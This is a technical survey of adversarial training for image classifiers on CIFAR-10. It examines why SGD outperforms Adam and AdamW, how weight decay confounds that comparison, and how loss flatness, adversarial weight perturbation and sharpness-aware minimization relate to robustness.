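Weight decay stays on during adversarial training but runs for too few steps to shrink the weights much. Each step shrinks them by a fraction of about ηλ, so over k^(2+c₁)/η steps the total shrinkage is roughly k²/d. For k = d^0.36, this tends to zero as d grows, and for 10,000 features it is about 8%, ignoring constants. Because the shrinkage is small and affects the main feature and the mixture equally, the loss gradient at the perturbed inputs must be what removes the mixture.

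Gradient descent with weight decay creates the mixtures in the first theorem and removes them in the second. The only relevant change between the two is that adversarial training perturbs the inputs, so the common summary credits the wrong part of the procedure. Neither theorem compares optimizers. Allen-Zhu and Li blame the inductive bias of gradient descent for the weakness of standard training, but they are comparing the solution it finds with other solutions that fit the data equally well, not with the solution Adam would find.

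### Evidence from real networks

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification in AlexNet and two residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used SGD with a momentum of 0.9 throughout, and a weight decay of 0.0005 for AlexNet and 0.0001 for the residual networks. The table gives their results for ResNet-34, with robust accuracy measured using seven steps of PGD under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
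|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| AT from random weights | 71.6% | 45.7% |
| AT from standard-trained weights | 73.7% | 46.0% |

The last two rows are relevant to the theory because it starts AT from a trained network, while most practitioners start from random weights. The starting point made little difference to accuracy.

If purification is the right description, a neuron's weights should point in nearly the same direction before and after adversarial training, but in a very different direction from their random starting values. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this with the cosine of the angle between weight vectors, ignoring its sign. They suggest rough thresholds of at least 0.8 for the first comparison and at most 0.2 for the second. They report this pattern in AlexNet and in the deeper layers of ResNet-34.

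To isolate one layer of ResNet-34, they first applied adversarial training to the whole network and froze the layers below the chosen one. They then reset the remaining layers to random values and gave them standard training, followed by adversarial training. After the standard stage, robust accuracy was 0%, even though the frozen layers came from a robust network. After the adversarial stage, it was above 42%.

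They stopped this last stage once accuracy matched that of the original robust network. They explain that, with weight decay, longer training could change individual neurons too much or even make two neurons swap places. So in these experiments weight decay could disturb the pattern but was not its cause. Stopping early also weakens the evidence, because weights trained for less time will stay closer to their earlier values.

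In a second test, Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the mixtures in the attacks by rebuilding images and adversarial perturbations from as few features of robust networks as possible. Images needed few features, on average at most 4.05% of those in AlexNet's first layer. Perturbations computed against standard-trained networks needed more features than those computed against robust ones, as expected if AT had removed a dense weakness. Training with stronger attacks also purified the features more visibly. These results support the account of what AT does, but every network was trained with the same optimizer and some weight decay, so the experiments cannot isolate the effect of either.

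### Purification without weight decay

Later theory suggests that weight decay is not necessary. In *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied which networks minimize the loss on perturbed inputs, rather than the training process. Their data model is nearly the same, but their objective has no regularizer. They considered two-layer networks whose neurons may each respond to one feature or several.

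The paper's central lemma bounds how far a small perturbation of length ε can shift the output. In the example with 10,000 equally important features, ten of them active, the largest possible shift lies between 3.2ε and 100ε. The lower value is ε times the length of the vector of label weights for the active features, and the upper value uses the label weights for all features. Only pure networks, in which each neuron holds a single feature, reach the lower value. Many impure networks come as close as pure ones to the minimum of the standard loss, but in networks close to the minimum of the adversarial loss, all but a vanishing share of neurons are pure.

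As in Khoury's linear result, the AT loss determines the kind of solution at its minimum, so any optimizer that got close enough to the minimum would purify the network. But Khoury's loss was convex, and Xing and colleagues don't claim that SGD, Adam or any other method reaches the minimum in their setting.

They also extend the result to contrastive pre-training, in which a network learns without labels to tell whether two noisy views come from the same underlying example. AT purifies the neurons almost entirely through non-matching pairs. In a matching pair, a feature absent from one view is also absent from the other, so perturbing it hardly changes their similarity score. If the second view in a non-matching pair contains that feature, the perturbation does damage. Once pre-training has purified the neurons, standard training on a later task is enough for robustness, without repeating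 AT.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyze training with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Their inputs consist of patches, like small regions of an image. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature and many contain a weak, non-robust one, and both features predict the label. In their simulation, one patch has the robust feature at strength 2 and fifteen have the non-robust feature at strength 1. How fast the network learns each feature early in training depends on the sum of its cubed strengths across patches, which is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one. Under standard training, the network therefore learns mainly the non-robust feature.

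AT begins the same way, but once the network relies on the non-robust feature, the inner attack starts to target it. The perturbation limit of 1.2 is enough to cancel a feature of strength 1 but leaves at least 40% of one of strength 2, so only the robust feature keeps growing. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then began to rise. Li and Li also found that on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), standard training mostly learned non-robust features, while AT held these back and strengthened the robust ones.

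Allen-Zhu and Li hold that AT mostly cleans features the network already has, and neither learns new robust features nor discards non-robust ones. In Li and Li's theorem, AT instead changes which features the network relies on. The papers disagree because their data models differ. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, a dense mixture is a by-product of training that contributes almost nothing on ordinary inputs, whereas Li and Li's non-robust features are useful for prediction. Real images may well contain both. In theory, AT produces a robust network in either case, and Li and Li's proof does not require weight decay.

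*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) takes the same approach, following a network's weights on signal and on noise during AT. At each step, the signal weights grow by at least an amount proportional to (α − ε)³, where α is the strength of the signal and ε is the attack radius. When ε is half of α, this guaranteed growth is an eighth of what it would be without an attack. The signal weights never shrink, but this would not be guaranteed if the update included weight decay.

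### What is known about Adam

None of these proofs covers AT with Adam, and replacing gradient descent with Adam would change them substantially. In Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis, the mixture stays small because the gradient for each of its components is about k/d times the gradient for the main feature. Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, ignores such differences in size. If each feature corresponded to a single input coordinate, sign descent on the full dataset would at first enlarge every component of the mixture as fast as the main feature.

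That is an incomplete explanation of why Adam gives less robust networks. Under adversarial training, sign descent could also remove the mixture faster. The outcome would depend on how the features align with the input coordinates, an alignment that doesn't affect gradient descent. Adam's averaging over noisy batches would also change the result.

The existing theory of Adam with weight decay covers standard training, and its conclusions depend on the batch size. *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (2021) analysed a case where gradient descent learns the true feature while Adam fits part of the noise that points in the opposite direction. Gradient descent tends to learn the pattern with the larger ℓ2 norm, whereas what Adam learns depends on how sparse the patterns are. Both methods used weight decay, so weight decay alone did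 not ensure that the model learned the true feature.

With small batches, weight decay can remove some of the noise a network has memorized. According to *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025), the noise in any one example affects the gradient only when that example is in the batch. Between those batches, its contribution to Adam's running averages fades, and weight decay erases what the network had memorized. The true feature remains because it appears throughout the data. This is the closest theoretical support for the idea that weight decay purifies a network, but the same process would not obviously help against dense mixtures. A mixture correlates with the label across the whole dataset, so nearly every batch would reinforce it along with the true feature.

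*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that Adam learns more varied features than gradient descent in standard training, and this may also hold in adversarial training. The paper leaves the effect of weight decay to future research. A direct test would repeat Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements on adversarially trained networks, once with Adam in place of SGD and once without weight decay. None of the studies described here reports such a test.

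## 2020 to 2021: controlled comparisons and the weight-decay confound

Rice and colleagues showed that early stopping could match nearly all the reported improvements on plain AT. Their main example was TRADES, a method that balances clean accuracy against robust accuracy. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 under twenty steps of PGD. Plain AT reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint with the same wide residual network and attack. TRADES also depended on early stopping, and its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues let it run to the end.

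In one PreActResNet-18 run logged in the code repository *robust overfitting* (2020), the learning rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.01 after 60 epochs, and robust accuracy on the test images rose from 47.2% to 51.7% within a single epoch. It peaked at 52.6% four epochs later and ended at 48.1% after 110 epochs.

Rice and colleagues also compared learning-rate schedules for SGD, testing a stepwise schedule, which cuts the rate tenfold at fixed epochs, against four smoother ones, including cosine and cyclic schedules. None of the smoother schedules matched the stepwise schedule's best checkpoint. They then varied the stepwise schedule on a PreActResNet-18, whose best checkpoint normally had 53.3% accuracy under PGD-10. Starting at 0.5 instead of 0.1 lowered this by 4.3 points, to 49.0%, and cutting the rate to 0.05 instead of 0.01 lowered it to 50.7%. Cutting the rate further, to 0.006, raised accuracy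 to 54.0%. So the schedule that later comparisons adopted was one that worked especially well for SGD.

### One recipe, several optimizers

Pang and colleagues compared the settings of 21 published adversarial training methods and found little agreement. Training ran for 30 to 300 epochs, batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and weight decay was 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005. To measure the effect of these choices, they fixed one recipe and changed one part of it at a time.

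Pang and colleagues ran AT on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, with ten-step PGD as the inner attack. They trained for 110 epochs in batches of 128, using SGD with momentum, an initial learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005. They cut the learning rate tenfold after 100 epochs and again after 105. For Adam and AdamW, they lowered the initial learning rate to 0.0001. All results come from the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10. The table also includes Nesterov momentum, a variant that computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights.

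| Network and optimizer | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, momentum | 82.5% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| ResNet-18, Nesterov | 82.8% | 53.8% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 83.2% | 48.9% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 81.7% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| WRN-34-10, momentum | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |
| WRN-34-10, Nesterov | 86.8% | 56.3% | 51.9% |
| WRN-34-10, Adam | 81.0% | 52.5% | 46.5% |
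| WRN-34-10, AdamW | 80.7% | 50.3% | 45.8% |

Two further versions of SGD, which subtract the mean from each gradient, came within 0.6 points of ordinary momentum under AutoAttack. Adam and AdamW scored between 4.5 and 6.4 points below ordinary momentum. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Pang and colleagues did not repeat the optimizer runs, but when they trained a TRADES network five times from different random seeds, the standard deviation under AutoAttack was 0.1 points. Most of the other settings they tested, such as label smoothing or gradually raising the learning rate at the start, changed the result by less than a point.

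On ResNet-18, Adam had slightly higher clean accuracy than momentum but 4.5 points lower robust accuracy, so the damage was specific to robustness. On WRN-34-10, Adam and AdamW also lost about five points of clean accuracy, which suggests a more general failure to train the larger network well. Adam's robustness gap to momentum on WRN-34-10 also varied with the attack, from 4.1 points under PGD-10 to 5.7 points under AutoAttack.

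Pang and colleagues found that Adam and AdamW perform worse under the stepwise schedule, and they limited their conclusion to that schedule. In the notes to their released code, they label weight decay "Critical" and the optimizer "Insignificance". Although the choice of optimizer made a difference of up to six points, the second label makes sense as advice to someone who already uses SGD with momentum, since no alternative improved on it.

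### Weight decay matters as much as the optimizer

On WRN-34-10 with SGD, reducing weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0002 lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.2% to 48.7%, and reducing it to 0.0001 lowered accuracy to 46.4%. That is almost the same as Adam's 46.5% and slightly above AdamW's 45.8%. On WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide, the same reductions lowered accuracy from 53.3% to 49.0% and 47.6%. All three decay values were in common use, so this setting alone could account for several points of the difference between two adversarial training methods in a published comparison.

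The size of the weight-decay effect depends on the type of training. For TRADES, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.9 points. For two faster forms of AT, which trained for 15 and 24 epochs on cyclic schedules, the same change added only 1.1 and 1.4 points.

Clean accuracy on WRN-34-10 stayed between 85.9% and 86.1% at all three weight-decay values, so anyone tuning the decay on clean images would have had little reason to prefer one of them.

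Part of the benefit of stronger decay comes from delaying robust overfitting. Networks with weak decay learned faster at first and began to overfit earlier. Pang and colleagues tested whether this explained the whole benefit by cutting the learning rate of the weak-decay runs after 40 epochs, just before overfitting set in. These networks reached the same clean accuracy as the network with a decay of 0.0005 but were still less robust. Plots of the decision boundary around test images showed wider margins at the higher decay. Feature purification does not obviously account for this, because in Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis decay shrinks a neuron's main feature and its dense mixture by the same proportion. Later researchers looked for an explanation in the flatness of the loss.

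More decay is not always better. *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) introduced DS-Net, a network that combines several kinds of building block, and varied its weight decay in AT on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under twenty steps of PGD was as follows:

| Weight decay | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 48.3% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 52.7% | 49.7% |

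Changing weight decay by 0.0001 from its best value could lower accuracy by more than four points. Rice and colleagues missed this sensitivity because they searched in much coarser steps and tried nothing below 0.0005. Their best setting improved on ordinary early stopping by only 0.3 points.

DS-Net also compares optimizers. Training its blocks with SGD gave the 54.1% in the table, while Adadelta gave 41.1%, Adam 40.8%, Adagrad 39.3% and RMSProp 37.5%. These gaps of 13 to 17 points are far larger than the ones Pang and colleagues measured, but they are based on PGD alone. The SGD figure is also the peak of a narrow curve over weight decay, and the value that works best for SGD may not suit the other optimizers.

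### The same decay setting shrinks weights by different amounts

The update rules and their settings determine how much weight decay shrinks the weights under each optimizer, though Pang and colleagues do not calculate this.

With SGD, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1 shrink each weight by 0.005% per step, and momentum of 0.9 multiplies this by ten, to about 0.05%.

Momentum does not enlarge the decoupled decay in AdamW. Pang and colleagues used PyTorch, whose version of AdamW multiplies the decay by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, the weights shrink by a fraction of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per step, one ten-thousandth of the shrinkage in SGD.

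An epoch of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 takes 391 steps. The table converts the shrinkage into the time decay alone would take to halve a weight. The last column repeats the robust accuracy for WRN-34-10.

| Optimizer and decay | Shrinkage per step | Epochs to halve a weight | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.0005 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 | 52.2% |
| SGD with momentum, 0.0002 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 | 48.7% |
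| SGD with momentum, 0.0001 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 18 | 46.4% |
| AdamW, 0.0005 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 35,000 | 45.8% |

Over the first 100 epochs, decay would shrink each weight in the AdamW network by about 0.2%, so that network effectively had no weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.0001, AdamW would need a decay coefficient of 5 to match the shrinkage in SGD.

The last row assumes that AdamW kept the recipe's decay of 0.0005, since the paper gives no other value. The conclusion does not depend much on this assumption, because even PyTorch's default decay for AdamW, 0.01, would produce a shrinkage of only 10⁻⁶ per step, 500 times less than in SGD.

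Differences in notation make this mistake easy to make. Loshchilov and Hutter's original notation doesn't multiply the decay by the learning rate, so a decay of 0.0005 in that notation would match the shrinkage in SGD. Lightrun, a developer-tools company, reproduces a 2021 exchange in which a user of another optimizer's code asked about the discrepancy. Someone replied that a PyTorch decay of 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.001 corresponds to 0.0001 in the paper's notation.

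Adam's coupled decay shrinks some weights more than others, as Loshchilov and Hutter identified. At the settings above, a weight with gradients around 0.01 shrinks by 5 × 10⁻⁶ per step, while one with gradients around 0.0001 shrinks by 5 × 10⁻⁴, as in SGD. Adam therefore decays weights with small gradients substantially, while AdamW decays almost nothing. This could explain why Adam beat AdamW under AutoAttack on both networks, by 1.6 and 0.7 points, although AdamW usually does better in standard image classification.

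### Normalization turns decay into a change of step size

Shrinking the weights does not necessarily make the network's function simpler. Most layers in a residual network feed into batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output to a standard mean and spread. If all the weights of such a neuron double, normalization cancels the change, so only the direction of its weight vector affects the network's function. Heo, Chun and colleagues (2020) found in *AdamP* that this holds for 95.5% of the parameters in a ResNet-18.

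The length of these weight vectors still affects training, because a step of a given size turns a long vector through a smaller angle than a short one. The effective step size is therefore the size of the step divided by the length of the vector. Doubling the length also halves the gradient, so SGD's effective step falls to a quarter. Adam's falls only to a half, because its step hardly depends on the scale of the gradient.

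Without decay, the length keeps growing. Since changing the length leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient is always at right angles to the weight vector w, and by Pythagoras' theorem a plain SGD step gives

‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate. Each step lengthens the vector and makes later steps less effective. Weight decay shortens it again. If decay shrinks the vector by a fraction s per step, the two effects balance when the step is √(2s) times the length of the vector. For SGD without momentum at a learning rate of 0.1, this fraction is 1% with a decay of 0.0005 and 0.45% with a decay of 0.0001. Weak decay thus means smaller effective steps.

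AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per step, so it would need millions of steps to approach such a balance, but the whole run by Pang and colleagues lasted about 43,000. Its weight vectors could therefore grow almost unchecked, which would have slowed its effective progress long before the schedule cut the learning rate.

The effective step size may not explain everything that decay does. At the balance point it depends only on the product of learning rate and decay, so reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.06 should have much the same effect as reducing the decay from 0.0005 to 0.0003. Rice and colleagues found that a PreActResNet-18 lost 0.7 points at the lower starting rate, whereas DS-Net lost 5.9 points at the lower decay. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ, and Rice and colleagues lowered the rate only for the first 100 epochs. Decay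 also limits the size of the output scores by acting directly on the final layer, which has no normalization after it.

### AdamP

Momentum makes the weight vectors lengthen faster. Each gradient is at right angles to the weights when it is computed, but the momentum buffer also contains earlier gradients. The weights have turned since then, so the earlier gradients point partly outwards along the current weight vector and lengthen it without changing what the network computes. Heo and colleagues calculated that with a momentum of 0.9, the squared length eventually grows 19 times as much as without momentum, if the updates are equally large.

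AdamP is a version of Adam that removes the outward component from each update p before applying it:

q = p − (ŵ · p)ŵ

Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. AdamP applies this correction only where the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the weights, which is how it detects layers followed by normalization. The correction changes only how far each update turns the weights, not the direction in which they turn. It increased the training time of a ResNet-18 by 8%. Heo and colleagues applied the same correction to SGD and note that carefully chosen weight decay can also control the growth of the weight norm.

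In adversarial training, AdamP gained more than nine points over Adam. That is larger than the gap between Adam and SGD in the experiments of Pang and colleagues, although the set-ups differ and the two results are not directly comparable. AdamP still rescales each weight's step by its past gradients, which is the defining feature of adaptive methods, so the gain cannot come from dropping adaptivity. Adam's low robust accuracy may therefore be due more to its effective step size than to adaptivity. Because AdamP and stronger weight decay both limit the norm of the weights, the gain also indirectly supports the idea that AdamW suffered from too little decay.

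### Later evidence on decay, data and architecture

Tuning the decay continued to improve robustness after 2021. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) compared the best fixed decay for each dataset, found by grid search, with a decay that changes during training according to the relative strength of the loss gradient and the weight penalty. On a WideResNet-28-10, the adaptive decay improved robust accuracy by about 10% in relative terms on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, and it also raised clean accuracy. All of these experiments used SGD, so even SGD can do better than it does with a fixed decay of 0.0005. The paper did not test whether Adam or AdamW would gain more.

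*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added 20 million generated images to CIFAR-10. With the original images alone, robust accuracy peaked before epoch 90 of 400. With the generated images, the best network appeared at the end of training, and short runs left the network underfitted. With this much data, an optimizer comparison would depend much less on the choice of checkpoint, and an optimizer that only delays overfitting would lose its advantage.

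The architecture can reverse the ranking of optimizers. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of how design and training choices affect robustness, found that AdamW usually made ResNet and RegNetX networks less robust than SGD did, but made the lightweight networks MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2 more robust. On one version of MobileNetV3, replacing SGD with AdamW raised accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD attack from 11.4% to 21.6% and clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6%. Clean accuracy this high suggests standard training rather than AT, so the result is not direct evidence about AT's outer optimizer. The rise in clean accuracy also suggests that the SGD settings suited this network poorly, the reverse of the problem with AdamW on WRN-34-10.

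Pang and colleagues found Adam and AdamW worse only under a stepwise schedule, so a cyclic schedule would be a natural next test. They state that Rice and colleagues used Adam for their cyclic runs, but Rice and colleagues describe only SGD, and the run settings in their logs include no choice of optimizer. Those runs therefore cannot serve as a test of Adam.

### How much of the gap belongs to the optimizer

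It is well established for these two networks on CIFAR-10 that replacing SGD with Adam or AdamW in a recipe designed for SGD lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.5 to 6.4 points. The update rule itself could account for anywhere from none to all of that drop, because the replacement also removed most of the weight decay and changed the effective step size.

For WRN-34-10, the available SGD run closest to AdamW in decay uses 0.0001. AdamW trails this network by 0.6 points instead of 6.4, and Adam is level with it. Even this comparison favours SGD, whose weights still shrink 2,000 times as fast as AdamW's. However, weakening SGD's decay and switching to AdamW seem to have lowered accuracy by similar amounts for different reasons. SGD with weak decay still reached 85.9% on clean images, while AdamW reached only 80.7%, so missing decay does not explain all of AdamW's loss on this network. The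 learning rate may also have been too low, since Pang and colleagues report only one value for it. On ResNet-18, where Adam's clean accuracy did not suffer, missing decay better explains the whole loss.

Pang and colleagues' results show that the best weight decay can change greatly with other parts of the recipe. When they replaced the network's ReLU activation with ELU or Tanh, they had to reduce the decay tenfold because the usual 0.0005 made the networks much worse. They describe no similar adjustment for the optimizers. Khoury had tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer, but not the weight decay. A decisive experiment would tune both learning rate and weight decay for each optimizer with the same number of trial runs, select the checkpoint on held-out images, and evaluate it with AutoAttack.

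## 2020 to 2025: flat minima and sharpness-aware training

By the end of a long adversarial training run, a network is far more robust on its training images than on new ones. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) reports that a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs reached 84% robust accuracy on the training images but only 43% on the test images. In standard training, the gap between training and test accuracy stays below ten points. The paper linked the size of the robust gap to flatness, meaning how little the robust loss rises when the weights change. If SGD reached flatter minima than Adam, flatness could explain why networks trained with SGD are more robust.

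Training minimizes the robust loss on the training images, but the loss on test images has its minimum at slightly different weights. Suppose the two losses have the same shape and their minima are 0.1 apart along one weight. If the loss rises by the square of the distance from its minimum, the trained network's test loss is 0.01 above its minimum. If the loss rises a hundred times as steeply, the difference is 1. This argument concerns only the gap between training and test loss, since a network that has learned very little can have a flat loss and do equally badly on both sets of images.

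Wu and colleagues also give a more formal argument, from a type of result called a PAC-Bayes bound. It applies to a network whose weights receive random noise in proportion to their length. With high probability, the expected robust error of this noisy network on new data is at most the sum of three terms:

- the robust error of the original network on the training data;
- the average increase in that error caused by the noise, which is a measure of flatness;
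- a term that depends on the relative size of the noise and the number of training examples.

A flat network therefore has a better guarantee. But the guarantee is only an upper limit, so a sharp network could still generalize well.

### Measuring flatness

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, turned the idea into two measures. Let R(w) be the robust loss at weights w, the same quantity that AT minimizes but averaged over test images. The measures compare R(w) with the robust loss after a change ν to the weights:

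average-case flatness = E_ν[ R(w + ν) ] − R(w)

worst-case flatness = max_ν R(w + ν) − R(w)

Despite the names, lower values mean a flatter loss. In both measures, the change to each layer l must satisfy

‖ν⁽ˡ⁾‖₂ ≤ ξ‖w⁽ˡ⁾‖₂

For the average-case measure, Stutz and colleagues used ten random weight changes with ξ = 0.5, so a change could be up to half as long as the layer's weights. For the worst case, they searched by gradient ascent and set ξ to a fraction of a percent, because the loss rises much faster in the worst direction. They computed new adversarial perturbations of the images for each altered network. Wu and colleagues argued that earlier studies had found no link between flatness and robustness because they reused perturbations computed for the original network, which understates the loss.

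A two-layer network shows why the size of ν must depend on each layer's weights. Take f(x) = a · ReLU(bx), once with a = b = 1 and once with a = 0.1 and b = 10. Both versions are the same function, which outputs x for positive x and 0 otherwise. For positive x, adding 0.1 to a changes the output to 1.1x in the first version and 2x in the second. The second version is much sharper by this unscaled test, and other choices of a and b can make the difference arbitrarily large. If a instead grows by 10%, the output is 1.1x in both versions.

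The same problem affects the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that many studies use to measure sharpness. At x = 1, the second derivative of the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)² with respect to a is 1 in the first version of the example and 100 in the second. Stutz and colleagues observed this problem in an adversarially trained ResNet-18, where batch normalization cancels any rescaling of the convolutional layers. Halving those layers' weights raised the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian from 1,990 to 7,936, and doubling them lowered it to 505. Robust accuracy did not change, and the two scaled measures barely changed.

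### Flatness across seventy networks

Stutz and colleagues applied AT to more than 70 versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The versions differed in their AT method, data augmentation, activation function, learning-rate schedule or regularization. Across all models, robust loss on test images had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness and 0.54 with worst-case flatness. The average-case flatness of the loss on clean images had a correlation of only 0.27 with robust loss.

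Within a single run, flatness also decreased by both measures when robust overfitting set in and the test robust loss began to rise. Early stopping consistently selected flatter weights. Wu and colleagues had already seen this pattern in plots of the loss for several architectures and datasets, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training.

The strong correlation is with robust loss, which differs from robust accuracy. An overfitted network can have a robust loss of about 4, whereas giving all ten classes equal probability would yield 2.3. At such high values, differences in loss mostly reflect how confident the network is in its wrong answers. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, cut the average-case score from 1.22 to 0.65 but added only 1.6 points of accuracy under AutoAttack.

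The table gives results for the runs most relevant to the choice of optimizer. The flatness scores describe the final weights.

| Training | AutoAttack, last checkpoint | AutoAttack, early stopping | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum (baseline) | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.22 | 6.49 |
| No weight decay | 34.3% | 39.7% | 2.53 | 11.75 |
| Weight decay of 0.05 | 41.9% | 45.2% | 0.51 | 3.94 |
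| Weight averaging | 40.0% | 47.0% | 1.29 | 6.00 |
| Entropy-SGD | 42.4% | 44.8% | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| SGD, constant learning rate | 37.1% | 41.1% | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Adam | 42.5% | 42.5% | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Each accuracy comes from 1,000 test images and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so small differences are unreliable. The baseline's weight decay is also uncertain. Stutz and colleagues report it as 0.005, but they also list a separate run at 0.005 with different results. The baseline's accuracy is between the accuracies of the runs with no weight decay and with 0.001, which suggests the true value was 0.0005.

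Strong weight decay made the network flatter and reduced overfitting, but it did not improve the early-stopped result. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights, w̄ ← τw̄ + (1 − τ)w, and uses w̄ for prediction. If the weights oscillate around a minimum, their average should lie nearer its centre. Weight averaging with τ = 0.9975 gave the best early-stopped accuracy in the table, but the final network was no flatter than the baseline.

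Entropy-SGD is designed to find flat regions of the loss. Before each weight update, an inner loop takes noisy gradient steps to explore nearby weights, and the update favours regions where the loss is low throughout. It produced the flattest network in the table and reduced overfitting substantially. With early stopping, its accuracy was about the same as the baseline's.

### SGD did not reach flatter minima than Adam

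The belief that SGD finds flatter minima than Adam comes from standard training. It need not hold in AT, because the flatness of the clean loss is weak evidence about the robust loss. Stutz and colleagues did not set out to compare optimizers, but they included a run with Adam. Contrary to what the flatness explanation predicts, Adam's final network was about twice as flat as SGD's on the average-case measure and seven times as flat on the worst-case one, and it was also more robust. With early stopping, however, SGD was more robust by 2.9 points.

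Adam's flatness probably reflects how little the network had learned. The network trained with Adam had 47.7% robust accuracy on training images, compared with 89.3% for SGD, and 74.2% clean test accuracy, compared with 79.8%. When Stutz and colleagues used SGD without ever lowering the learning rate, the network also fitted the training images less closely. It was about as flat as Adam's and no more robust than the overfitted baseline.

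A fairer test would measure flatness at SGD's best checkpoint, before overfitting made the loss sharper, and would tune Adam as carefully as SGD. A single run is not enough to show that Adam generally finds flatter robust minima, but it does not support the claim that SGD's advantage comes from flatness.

The comparison also shows that judging flatness by eye can be misleading. In plots of the robust loss along random directions, Adam's minimum looked less flat than SGD's, even though its average-case score, where lower means flatter, was less than half of SGD's.

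### Adversarial weight perturbation

Correlations cannot show that flatness causes robustness, but a method that deliberately flattens the loss provides a stronger test. Wu and colleagues proposed adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the weights as well as the images. With the default settings, a training step goes as follows:

1. The inner attack perturbs the images with ten steps of PGD.
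2. One gradient step changes the weights from w to w + v to raise the loss on those images. In each layer, the length of v is at most a fraction γ of the length of the weights, typically 0.005.
3. The network computes the gradient at w + v, and SGD applies the resulting update to the original weights w.

The update is w ← w − η∇L(w + v), where L is the loss on the perturbed images. AWP adds one gradient computation to the eleven or so in each step of AT, and Wu and colleagues found that this increased training time by about 8%.

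On a PreActResNet-18, AWP raised the best accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.8% to 55.4%. With a larger γ of 0.01, accuracy at the last checkpoint rose from 44.4% to 54.7%, so AWP removed most of the robust overfitting. On WRN-34-10, AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.6% to 54.0% for plain AT and from 53.1% to 56.2% for TRADES. The smallest of the five reported gains under AutoAttack was 0.5 points, for a method that already used extra unlabelled images.

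The gain for plain AT on WRN-34-10 is much smaller than the six-point gap Pang and colleagues found between SGD and both Adam and AdamW on the same architecture. If flatness explained that whole gap, the choice of optimizer would have to affect robustness more than a method designed to flatten the loss does.

Wu and colleagues found that AWP flattened the loss, and Stutz and colleagues confirmed this with both of their measures. But the flattest networks were not the most robust. At γ = 0.02, AWP gave the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Random weight perturbations had to be about as large as the weights themselves to flatten the loss as much as AWP did, and at that size they reduced robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues concluded that a flatter loss narrows the robustness gap but improves test robustness only if the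 network also becomes robust on its training images.

AWP can also improve robustness without making the final network flatter. When Stutz and colleagues limited the weight perturbation to 0.1% of each layer's length, AWP increased final accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.2% to 41.3%. Yet the network was sharper than the baseline on both measures, with scores of 1.44 and 13.82. The benefit in that run must have come from something else, or from a form of flatness that neither measure captures.

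### SAM without adversarial training

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) uses almost the same weight perturbation but trains on clean images. Its objective, apart from weight decay, is

min over w of E [ max over ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(w + v, x, y) ]

SAM computes the gradient g at the current weights w and sets v = ρg/‖g‖₂. It then computes a second gradient at w + v and uses it to update w. Each step takes two gradient computations, twice as many as standard training but far fewer than AT. The original SAM limits the total length of v, while AWP limits the perturbation relative to the size of each layer's weights, so rescaling the layers can change SAM's effect. SAM can also be the outer optimizer in AT, and Yan and colleagues compared it with Muon in that setting.

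SAM was meant to improve clean accuracy, but it might also make a network more robust to changes in its inputs. If a layer computes z = Wx, changing either W or x changes z. If later layers tolerate the changes in z caused by weight perturbations, they may also tolerate some of those caused by input perturbations.

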